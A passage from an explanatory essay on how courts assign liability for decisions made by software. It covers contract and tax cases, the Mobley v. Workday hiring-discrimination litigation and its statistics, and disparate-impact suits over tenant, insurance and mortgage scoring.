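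The Federal Court of Australia ruled for the tax office by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter looked like a decision, but the official had never made up his mind to cancel the interest, so there was nothing for the taxpayer to enforce. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change as officials hand more work to machines, and that an authority should not be able to disown something it sent out in the form of an ordinary decision.

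Contract law has long enforced deals without requiring a mental process at the moment they are made. Lord Denning said in a 1970 case about a car park that the owner of a ticket machine makes his offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money. In *Quoine* nobody on either side knew that the trades were happening, and they were binding anyway. The tax case differed because a statute had given a particular official the power to cancel the taxpayer's interest, and the majority asked whether he had used it. Even so, Kerr had the stronger argument about fairness, because the tax office chose the template and the process for sending it, while the taxpayer had no way to find out what the official had been thinking. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of the official responsible for it.

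### The rule and who it applies to

These rulings come from four countries and different areas of law, and one is under appeal. All except *Pintarich* are consistent with a single rule. When nobody made the particular decision, the court asks why people designed the software to act as it did, what instructions they gave, and what they knew while it was running.

The rule is harder to apply when a vendor writes the software and an operator uses it. *Quoine* refers to the knowledge of the programmer "or the person running the algorithm", but it does not cover what happens when only one of them knows something. If a vendor's engineer knows that a hotel pricing program uses rivals' private data and the hotel's manager does not, the engineer's knowledge is evidence against the vendor. To use it against the hotel, a claimant would need something linking that knowledge to the hotel, such as a training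 session or an e-mail, just as Park's testimony linked the cancellation rules to Coscia.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

*Quoine* expressly concerned deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop differently for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own", but the appeal judges did not address this question.

The court's definition of "deterministic" combines two properties. The same input always gives the same output, and the program does only what its programmer told it to do and cannot develop responses of its own. A neural network can have the first property without the second. Once training is over and its settings are fixed, it can give the same answer every time, although nobody chose that answer or could have predicted it. The court's reasoning depends on the second property, because an output can be traced back to somebody's purpose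 only if somebody had a purpose for it.

Suppose Bathaee's imagined trading program, which taught itself to place and withdraw orders, arrived at exactly Coscia's pattern. Prosecutors would have no cancellation rules to read and no designer who remembered the word "decoy". The trading record would have the same gap between large and small orders, but it would show what the program did, not what its owner wanted. If the owner had told it only to make a profit and had no reason to suspect anything, a prosecutor would probably fail to prove intent for the first weeks of trading.

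If a compliance officer showed the person running a trading program the figures and explained how it was making its money, each further day of trading would be a choice. He would then be nearly certain that the program would place large orders and withdraw them, which is enough for intent under the definition in *Staub*. Whether that amounts to an "intent to cancel" under the spoofing law is an open question, but the prosecutor's case would be much stronger than before he knew. A vague awareness that the software sometimes trades improperly would be weaker evidence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), general knowledge of misuse was not enough to hold the social networks liable.

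The Singapore Court of Appeal treats wilful blindness, or shutting one's eyes to the obvious, as actual knowledge. An owner who switched off the program's logs after a first warning to avoid learning more could fall within that rule. An owner who never thought of keeping logs probably would not, but he might still be liable for carelessness where the law allows such a claim.

Systemic reliance works somewhat better for learned software. If a bank trains a model to approve loans and an applicant lies about his salary, an expert can run the application again with the true figure. If the model then refuses the loan, the lie made a difference. The bank must also show that it wanted this information. That should be fairly easy if it put a salary question on the form and fed the answers into the model. It would be much harder if the model was given an applicant's entire correspondence and approved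 him because of a detail that nobody at the bank had considered relevant.

### The Law Commission's discussion paper

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took up these problems in July 2025. Its *AI and the Law* has sections on causation, mental elements, opacity and the autonomy of AI systems. One of its examples, described in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, is a company that lets an AI system send investors messages that nobody checks, some of which contain false statements. An offence that requires knowledge is then hard to prove, because no employee knew what the messages contained. Recklessness is the obvious alternative, but a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody was aware of the risk.

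Under the rule in the decided cases, the company's choice to send unchecked messages would be the main evidence. That choice could help to show recklessness if the company had seen similar errors in testing or the vendor had warned it, but it would not show that anyone knew of a particular false statement. Once investors complained, the company could no longer plausibly say that it did not know.

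The Law Commission warned of "liability gaps", which the law firm Wiggin explains as cases where no person or company is liable for what an AI system does. Meghan Higgins of Pinsent Masons, the firm that acted for SKAT, said in response to the paper that the law usually holds responsible whoever caused the harm by acting or failing to act. She said responsibility is harder to work out when the companies that developed, trained and deployed a system all failed to anticipate the result. The decided cases do not contradict her, because in each of them somebody had written the program or designed the procedure.

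The paper made no proposals for reform, but it discussed giving AI systems legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and be sued. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reported that the paper called this a "perhaps radical" option. MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025) adds that the Commission did not think current systems were complex enough to justify it. Legal personality might settle who has to pay when a system causes harm, if the system had money or insurance. It would help much less with claims that depend on knowledge or intent. B2C2, for example, already had legal personality, but the judges still had to determine what Maxime Boonen was thinking when he entered the number 10.

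## Rejection rates as evidence of discrimination by hiring software

In a disparate impact case, a rejected applicant has to prove that a hiring practice gave her group worse results. Unlike the dispute in *Quoine*, the case does not depend on what anyone was thinking. Her main evidence is usually a comparison of selection rates, but Derek Mobley, who brought the leading American case about hiring software, began with a list of his own rejections instead.

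### The three steps and who carries the burden

Under Title VII, the burden of proof changes hands twice:

1. The claimant must prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that it refused to adopt an alternative that would have met its needs with less disparate impact.

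In 1989 the Supreme Court required employers only to offer some evidence of a business reason at the second step. Congress reversed that in 1991, so an employer now has to persuade the court. Congress also let courts treat a hiring process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis, which could help a claimant who faces a model with hundreds of interacting inputs.

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over, is easier on employers. The employer still has the burden of proof at the second step, but it only has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and there is no third step.

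### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people apply in one year to the hospital that rejected the maintenance technician, and the hospital uses a program to select which applications go to a recruiter.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicants** | 600 | 400 |
| **Sent to a recruiter** | 180 | 90 |
| **Selection rate** | 30% | 22.5% |

The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.75. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of disparate impact. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for enforcement, and judges do not have to follow it.

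A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The program passed 27 percent of all applicants, so if sex made no difference, about 108 of the 400 women should have passed. Only 90 did, a shortfall of 18. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number would typically stray from 108 by chance, is √(400 × 0.27 × 0.73 × 600/999), or about 6.9. (The last factor corrects for the women being a large part of the whole pool.) The shortfall is about 2.6 standard deviations, and chance would produce a gap that wide, in either direction, less than once in 100 tries. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about the selection of grand jurors, the Supreme Court wrote that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a suspect explanation.

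The ratio and the significance test can lead to different conclusions. If only 100 people had applied and the program had passed 18 of 60 men and 9 of 40 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would produce a gap that large about four times in ten. With 100,000 applicants and rates of 30 and 29 percent, the ratio would look harmless at 0.97, but the gap would be about 3.4 standard deviations. A large vendor processes so many applications that almost any difference will be statistically significant. The parties then argue about whether the difference is big enough to matter and what caused it.

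Neither measure shows why the rejection rates differ. If the job requires an electrician's licence and more of the men have one, the program might only be checking licences. The hospital's applicant would need an expert to compare men and women with similar qualifications, or to rerun the program with altered applications.

### One man's rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them turned him down. He sued Workday but none of the employers. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she found too little in it to show that Workday acted for the employers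 or that a specific practice caused a disparity.

Mobley refiled with more detail, and in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024) the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the case proceed. Lin first had to decide whether discrimination law covers vendors. The federal statutes apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed it a traditional hiring function such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged this, partly by quoting Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates.

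Lin used a common example from the view that software is only a tool to show when a vendor is not an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in the choice. Workday's software allegedly took part in choosing applicants. At the hearing, Lin also asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an intentional discrimination claim would require the employer to know. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case if vendors could not be agents.

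On the impact claim, Mobley could not compare selection rates because he did not know who had got the jobs. Lin thought his record of rejections could stand in for a comparison at this stage. She compared it to one employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants like him, since Workday was the common factor in every application. She also relied on his allegations that Workday trained its tools on biased data and that the tools used personality tests on which people with mental health conditions do worse.

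The timing of the rejections supported Mobley's argument on causation. He applied for one customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., and Lin inferred that a program had probably made the decision. Together with the number of rejections, the training-data allegations and published research on biased algorithms, this made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

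Those allegations were enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but each inference is fairly weak as proof. One man sent all hundred applications, so anything in his CV that put employers off, whether or not it was a lawful reason to reject him, could explain every rejection. A reply at 1:50 a.m. suggests automation, but an employer can set up its own automatic rejection, for instance for anyone who answers "no" to a question about a required licence.

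Most job applications are rejected. In September 2026, the claimants cited a Workday witness's testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, only about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offers. But chances vary greatly between people, and those who have sent 100 applications are mostly people employers keep turning down.

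Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She accepted that Workday's tools could have picked up Mobley's race and age from his college and his 1995 graduation. But he had argued only that Workday knew about the unequal effects, and under Ninth Circuit precedent an employer's awareness of a policy's effects on a group does not prove that it intended them. She allowed him to ask to revive the claims if discovery produced evidence of intent.

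### A claim for applicants over 40

In May 2025 the age claim grew from one man's case into a collective action, which others with similar claims can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. It includes them only if the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically.

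The ruling established little about the software. At this first stage the test is about as lenient as the one for a motion to dismiss, and the only direct consequence is a court-approved notice inviting others to join. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that judges grant such requests almost routinely. Four more applicants had sworn that they submitted hundreds of applications through Workday and that employers rejected nearly all of them. Workday wanted Lin to demand more proof because the two sides had already exchanged some evidence. She refused because companies could then gain an advantage by holding back documents until after this ruling.

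Individual rejections mattered much less after this. Lin wrote that the main question was whether the system disadvantaged people over 40 as a group, so the court did not need to examine each person's qualifications, number of applications or rejection rate. The injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which can happen to someone who isn't the best candidate. A court can order changes to the software based on that injury alone. Applicants who want money may also have to show that they were qualified, which Lin suggested could be decided later at trial.

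Workday also denied that it recommends anyone. Lin pointed to Workday's description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in a CV with those in a job advertisement and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She left the two sides to settle which of these ratings counts as a refusal to recommend. The answer affects who belongs to the collective. It also affects the selection rates, which depend on which ratings the expert counts as success.

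### The two rulings of 2026

Workday next challenged the age claim by arguing again that the ADEA's ban on practices with a disparate impact does not protect job applicants. Lin had rejected this argument in a footnote in 2024. Title VII's ban covers both employees and applicants, but the matching passage of the ADEA refers to a person's "status as an employee" and does not mention applicants. Two federal appeals courts, the Eleventh Circuit in 2016 and the Seventh Circuit in 2019, have read it to exclude applicants.

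Judge Lin ruled for the applicants a second time on 6 March 2026. According to the trade news site HR Dive, Workday relied on Congress's failed attempts to add applicants to the law, and Lin answered that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments. MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026) reported that she also dismissed the California claims and one claimant's disability claim, with permission to try again. Heather Bussing, a commentator who read the order, concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that it had changed very little.

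Bussing is right about the immediate effect, but the applicants could still lose the age claim. The dispute in this ruling was about what the statute means, so Lin inferred nothing from anyone's rejections. If the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court later agrees with the other two appeals courts, the claim will fail however strong the applicants' statistics are.

Lin ruled again on 22 June 2026, this time on the revised complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters there. An applicant who lives outside California and applied for a job outside the state may therefore be able to sue the vendor under California law. Workday argued that it could be liable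 only if the employer was. Lin disagreed, following a 2023 decision in which California's highest court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own part in hiring.

One claimant, Jill Hughes, had added an allegation that hiring software can detect illness from signs such as medical leave. On Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the same lawyers discuss the ruling and mention employment gaps as another such sign. They point out that Workday did not challenge whether these allegations were sufficient, but objected only that Hughes had no permission to add them, and lost. Lin has therefore not ruled on whether a gap in a CV can reveal an illness. She removed another applicant's new race claim and the theory that Workday discriminates in hiring its own staff, both for procedural reasons.

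### Different employers and changing models

On 14 September 2026 the claimants asked Lin to certify class actions, which would cover everyone who fits the class description unless they opt out. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, so as of December 2026 she has not decided whether the claims can be handled together.

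Workday's main objection is that there is no single practice to test. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news report on the two filings, lists three disputed features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. The employers' recruiters make the final decisions.

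Combining results from employers with different pass rates can distort a comparison. Suppose a warehouse and a bank use the same program, which treats older and younger people identically at both. The warehouse passes half of its applicants and the bank passes one in ten. If 400 younger people apply to the warehouse and 200 to the bank, 220 of the 600 pass, or 37 percent. If 100 older people apply to the warehouse and 300 to the bank, 80 of the 400 pass, or 20 percent. The ratio is about 0.55, far below the four-fifths threshold, although nobody discriminated.

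An expert can correct for this by calculating how many older people would be expected to get through for each job separately, then adding up the shortfalls. In this example she would expect 50 at the warehouse and 30 at the bank, which is how many got through, so the apparent disparity disappears. A disparity caused by bias would remain after the correction. The same method works when a vendor retrains its model, if someone recorded which version scored each application. Without those records, the expert would be averaging over programs that may have behaved differently.

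Lin gave the legal reply in 2025, writing that claimants can prove a policy's overall effect with statistics even if it affects some regions or divisions more than others, as happens in nearly every large case of this kind. She also thought that common evidence could show whether any bias came from the employers' preferences or from Workday's algorithms. She considered Workday's system similar to a single biased test given to every applicant, which the Supreme Court had accepted as a basis for a group claim in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*.

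That reply is convincing for a single feature that works the same way for every customer. It is less convincing for all three features together, and the claimants' allegation about training data makes it harder to defend. They say that Workday trains its AI on each employer's existing workforce, which Workday disputes. The allegation helped them in 2024 because it explained how bias could enter the software. But if it is true, the software may have learned something different at each company, and a bank with many older employees might have ended up with a model that favours older applicants. The claimants could answer that the training method is the common practice, but they would then have to show that it harms older applicants overall.

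Workday's evidence may be a bigger problem for the claimants than its argument about uniformity. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age-discrimination group. By its count, the claimants' sworn statements describe applications to 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and applicants to both were either rejected or heard nothing. If the count is right, roughly 80 percent of those employers could not have used the features to reject anyone, and the common factor that Lin saw in 2024 explains much less than it seemed to.

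When most applications fail anyway, a few people's experiences would not reveal even a difference as large as the one in the hospital example. Workday controls some of the missing evidence. At the 2025 hearing, its lawyers acknowledged that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. But the claimants carry the burden of proof, and under the stricter test at this stage, Lin will consider the evidence, not just their allegations.

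Workday also says that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation years to estimate age. If Workday's description is accurate, nobody has yet presented the basic comparison for the age claim, between the selection rates of people over 40 and younger people. Even if the claimants produce it, Workday could try to prove that it relied on reasonable factors other than age. No court has yet had to consider how a vendor would justify one feature for thousands of different jobs.

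### An age limit written into the program

Proof was much simpler in a 2022 case against iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, brought the case and alleged that the company's application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified applicants. One rejected woman applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview.

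Her second application changed only her birth date and got a different result, which met the "but for" test without any statistics. The alleged rule also showed intent, because a person has to choose the age cutoffs of 55 and 60. The EEOC could therefore sue for disparate treatment, and the company could not have defended the rule by arguing that age was a useful predictor of something else. iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court made findings about the software.

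Mobley could not easily have run the same experiment. iTutorGroup's applicant received a clear answer that depended on one field in a form. A model that has learned to score recent graduates higher might lower an older applicant's score from "good" to "fair", and he would see only a rejection that might have come anyway. He would need many paired applications, or access to the scores, to detect the difference.

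### Suing for the report instead of the result

In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, another vendor of hiring software, on a claim that does not rely on rejection rates. They sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on companies that compile reports about people for lenders, landlords and employers. The law requires an employer to get an applicant's permission before obtaining such a report and to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The company that compiled the report must show her its file on request and investigate any errors she disputes.

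Kistler and Bhaumik alleged that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside their applications and scores their likely success from zero to five, without giving them the rights that apply to consumer reports. Eightfold responded that it uses only data that candidates share or its customers provide. The dispute matters because the claimants must prove that Eightfold's scores are legally consumer reports, which is harder if the software only processes an employer's own files.

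The applicants suing Eightfold do not have to prove that its scores disadvantage any group, or that they lost a job because of a score. A win would give applicants a right to see and correct the files a vendor holds about them, but it would not show that Eightfold's software discriminates. With enough of these files, a lawyer could begin to compare groups before filing a discrimination suit.

### The government's retreat

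The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, when Workday was trying to have his case dismissed. It cited its own guidance on measuring the disparate impact of hiring algorithms but later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The administration's June 2026 memo added constitutional objections.

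An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the three steps are still part of Title VII and private claimants can still rely on them. All of Lin's rulings since May 2025 came after the order. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reported that AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, has filed a brief supporting the applicants. Disparate impact claims are less secure under the ADEA, where they rest on the Supreme Court's interpretation rather than an explicit list of steps.

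The order mainly deprives applicants of an investigator. The EEOC can demand an employer's hiring records before anyone files a lawsuit, while a private claimant has to get past a motion to dismiss first. The agency can still bring cases like the one against iTutorGroup, because that case concerned a deliberate age limit, but the order discourages it from investigating software that may have learned to reject older people without anyone intending it.

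## Credit, tenant and insurance scores and the cause of a disparity

Derek Mobley had no selection rates to compare when he sued, but people who sue over loans, flats and insurance usually have at least some statistics, and the dispute is over whether the software caused the disparity. Federal law forbids discrimination in housing, including mortgages, under the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and in every kind of lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Judges use much the same three steps as in a hiring case, and claimants have struggled most with the first, proving that a particular practice caused the unequal result.

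### What "robust causality" requires

The leading case concerned the federal tax credits that Texas gives to developers of low-income housing, and did not involve software. A Dallas group, the Inclusive Communities Project, alleged that the state agency approved too much of this housing in Black inner-city areas and too little in white suburbs. From 1999 to 2008, excluding homes for the elderly, the agency approved 49.7 percent of the proposed homes in areas that were less than 10 percent white, but 37.4 percent in areas that were at least 90 percent white.

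In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The majority feared that landlords and public bodies would adopt racial quotas if a statistical disparity alone could expose them to lawsuits, so it called for "robust causality". The claimant must identify a policy and show that it caused the disparity, which protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. After the case returned to Texas, the trial judge dismissed it in 2016 because the Inclusive Communities Project had objected to the agency's use of discretion in general and had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

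Appeals courts disagree about how much the phrase adds, according to a footnote in the Second Circuit's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026). The Ninth Circuit requires evidence that the challenged policy, "and not some other factor or policy", caused the disparity. The Fifth Circuit reads the 2015 decision as stricter than the federal housing department's regulation. The Second Circuit doubts that the phrase created a new rule, though it agrees that defendants are not liable for disparities they did not cause.

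A claimant may have to show that the score, rather than some other part of the process, caused the disparity. If she sues the vendor, she may also have to show that the vendor, rather than the operator who used the score, was responsible for the rejection. Four American cases have addressed these points.

| | SafeRent | CoreLogic | State Farm | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the software did** | Scored tenants and recommended accepting or declining them | Flagged criminal records that matched the landlord's settings | Allegedly sorted insurance claims by fraud risk | Scored mortgage applicants and put them in risk classes |
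| **Who made the final decision** | The landlord's managing agent | The landlord's managing agent | Claims staff | Human underwriters |
| **Ruling** | Claim survived a motion to dismiss | Vendor won at trial and on appeal | Claim partly survived a motion to dismiss | Judge refused to certify a class |

### One company's two screening products

SafeRent Solutions was formerly called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, so two of the four cases concern the same company. In July 2023, two federal judges ruled on its products within a week of each other and reached opposite results.

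In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger flat in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, whom an accident had left with a severe brain injury, could live with her. The managing company, WinnResidential, ran his name through CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product that searches criminal records. The landlord chooses which offences count, how serious they must be and how far back to look. Mikhail's report read "Record(s) Found", and a leasing agent told his mother he had been rejected. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. She got it dismissed, and WinnResidential let him move in 14 months after rejecting him.

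In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), Arroyo alleged that rejections based on criminal records fall more heavily on Hispanic applicants. After a ten-day trial, Judge Vanessa Bryant of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut ruled for CoreLogic on this claim. She thought the Fair Housing Act did not apply to the company at all. On 20 February 2026 the Second Circuit disagreed on that point, because the Act does not exclude any class of defendant, but it upheld the result. Arroyo had to prove a "direct relation" between what CoreLogic did and the rejection, and it was not enough that CoreLogic could have foreseen the rejection. WinnResidential had chosen the settings, decided which staff could see the full record, and made the final decision. The appeal judges therefore did not need to weigh Arroyo's statistics.

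Arroyo also relied on *Staub*, where a hospital could be liable for supervisors' biased reports although somebody else did the firing. The judges answered that WinnResidential had applied its own policies and was not a "mere conduit" for CoreLogic's. This is convincing about the program's settings, because a landlord who tells a program to flag pending charges has made that rule himself. The evidence that WinnResidential's staff used their own judgement is much weaker. The leasing agent could not see the record and ignored an instruction to verify it, and WinnResidential told a state commission that it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. But WinnResidential had chosen to hide the details from its leasing staff, so these facts are better evidence against the landlord than against the vendor.

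Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a subsidy under which a public agency pays most of the rent. The landlord's managing agent, Metropolitan Management Group, used the SafeRent Score, which SafeRent calculated from credit history and other records with a formula it did not disclose. The score came with a recommendation to decline her. She sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the agent replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

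Louis and another applicant did not have SafeRent's own results by race, so they relied on general statistics showing that Black and Hispanic renters tend to have lower credit scores and are more likely to use vouchers. They alleged that the score counted credit history heavily and ignored the voucher. The Justice Department (2023) argued in a statement to the court that SafeRent had misstated what a complaint must contain and that the Fair Housing Act covers screening companies. Judge Angel Kelley of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts let the disparate impact claim against SafeRent go ahead in the *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* of 26 July 2023.

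The judge made no findings about the score, and neither did any other court. In November 2024 the case ended in another settlement instead of a trial. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed that for five years it would not send landlords a score or recommendation for applicants who use vouchers unless independent experts had validated the scoring model.

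CrimSAFE applied the landlord's criteria, while the SafeRent Score applied the vendor's, and the managing agent allegedly treated the score as final. Louis would therefore have had a better argument than Arroyo that the vendor was responsible. Her statistics would have needed more work, because a national gap in credit scores does not show that the software rejected Black applicants more often than white applicants for the same buildings. Only SafeRent and its customers had the figures that could show this.

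### Insurance claims that take longer

Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners, alleged that State Farm's software flagged Black customers' insurance claims as possible fraud more often, which meant more paperwork, more calls and longer waits. They did not allege that the software had denied them anything. Their main evidence, in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), was a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. In the survey, Black customers were 39 percent more likely than white customers to have to send extra paperwork, and 20 percent more likely to have to deal with the company at least three times over a claim.

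On 11 September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall ruled that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged "a connection between State Farm's policy and the statistical racial disparities", Bloomberg Government reported. She dismissed other parts of the suit, including a claim that State Farm had made homes unavailable. The survey measured customers' experiences, so it could not separate the effect of a program from that of a claims handler's suspicion.

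According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge noted during discovery in February 2024 that neither the claimants nor the court knew whether any such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He ordered the parties to identify the tools first and postponed discovery of company-wide claims data to a later phase. In January 2025 the court refused the claimants' request to force State Farm to hand over more material, and discovery was still going on in February 2026.

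Kendall had rightly assumed at that early stage that the alleged software existed, but more than two years later the claimants still had no finding that it did.

### The bank with 14,000 rules

The Wells Fargo claimants got much more access to the system, and had a large gap in approval rates to explain. Bloomberg found that the bank approved 47 percent of Black homeowners' refinancing applications in 2020, while other lenders together approved 71 percent. Several suits followed, and Judge James Donato combined them with one already before him, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation*.

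A scorecard called the Enhanced Credit Score turned each applicant's credit-bureau data into a number. A program called the Risk Engine then applied the bank's rules and put the application in a risk class. Finally, a human underwriter looked at the results and approved or refused the loan.

The claimants' expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. She found that white applicants still had a significantly higher approval rate after she controlled for key underwriting factors. The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, largely accepted the calculation but argued that it could not show why the bank had refused any particular applicant, and that finding the reasons would require reading at least a sample of the files.

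On 5 August 2025, in *Order re Class Certification*, Judge Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let the claimants sue as a class of at least 119,100 people. He applied the Ninth Circuit's strict version of robust causality and found no evidence connecting the scoring system to the gap in approvals. The claimants had pointed out that the bank itself had found three potential proxies for race in the scorecard: serious past payment problems, the average age of a credit file, and recent credit inquiries. Donato replied that the claimants, not the bank, had to prove the cause.

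A gap in final approval rates does not show that a credit score caused it. Suppose a bank approves 80 percent of white applicants and 70 percent of Black applicants. If underwriters approve 90 percent of applicants of either race in the good risk class and 40 percent of the rest, and the score puts 80 percent of white applicants but only 60 percent of Black applicants in the good class, the score accounts for the whole gap. But the final approval rates would be the same if the score put 80 percent of both groups in the good class and underwriters approved Black applicants ten percentage points less often than white applicants in each class. In that case, the score would have nothing to do with the gap.

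An expert who had each applicant's risk class and final result could tell these situations apart. The claimants made their task harder by proposing a class that included applicants whom Wells Fargo's scorecard had approved but the bank then refused, probably for a reason other than the score.

Donato was less convincing on complexity. He doubted there was a common cause because up to 14,000 rules might apply to a loan. But the bank had described its scorecards as simple enough to work out by hand, with logic that fits on two or three sheets of paper. An expert could have recalculated every score without the three suspect items and counted how many applicants moved to a better class. The claimants do not appear to have offered such a test.

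Donato did not decide whether Wells Fargo discriminated. The claimants can still sue individually, and the clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in July 2026. In a similar mortgage suit, the Fourth Circuit upheld a refusal to certify a class seeking damages but held that the trial judge had been too early in ruling out a class seeking a court order, according to the opinion attached to Navy Federal Credit Union's *Application for first extension of time to file cert petition* (2026). Judge Lin, who sits in the same court as Donato, does not have to follow his ruling when she considers the Workday class in March 2027. Workday will presumably cite it, because the claimants in that case also have to connect different employers' rejections to one cause.

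### Proxies and predictors

Even a proven link between a score and a disparity may not settle a case, because lenders and landlords can reply that the score measures risk. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), a trade group for companies that collect consumer data, made this argument in its *Memorandum in Support of Defendant SafeRent Solutions, LLC's Motion to Dismiss* (2023), which argued that credit history plays an important part in managing risk. The tenants answered that a public agency pays most of a voucher holder's rent, so an old credit card debt is weak evidence of whether the landlord will be paid. A variable that predicts well for one group of applicants can predict poorly for another.

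In the strict sense, a variable is a proxy for race if it improves predictions only because it is correlated with race. An expert can test this by adding race to a copy of the model. If the model's weight on recent credit inquiries, for example, falls to almost nothing, the inquiries were a proxy for race. If the weight hardly changes, the inquiries help predict risk among people of the same race.

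A variable that passes that test can still do harm. The age of a credit file may predict default within every group, yet people whose families had little access to banks may have newer files. Disparate impact law does not ban every variable that varies with race. Lenders rightly object that such a ban would leave them with almost nothing to use, since income, savings and credit history all vary with race. Courts instead consider whether the lender needs the variable and whether an alternative would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

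A Finnish case was much simpler because the score used protected traits directly. In 2015 a man applied for credit to buy building materials online. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, scored him on his age, sex, first language and place of residence, using statistics on how often people in each group had failed to pay. It did not look at his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish instead of Finnish. On 21 March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds. It banned the practice and backed the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000.

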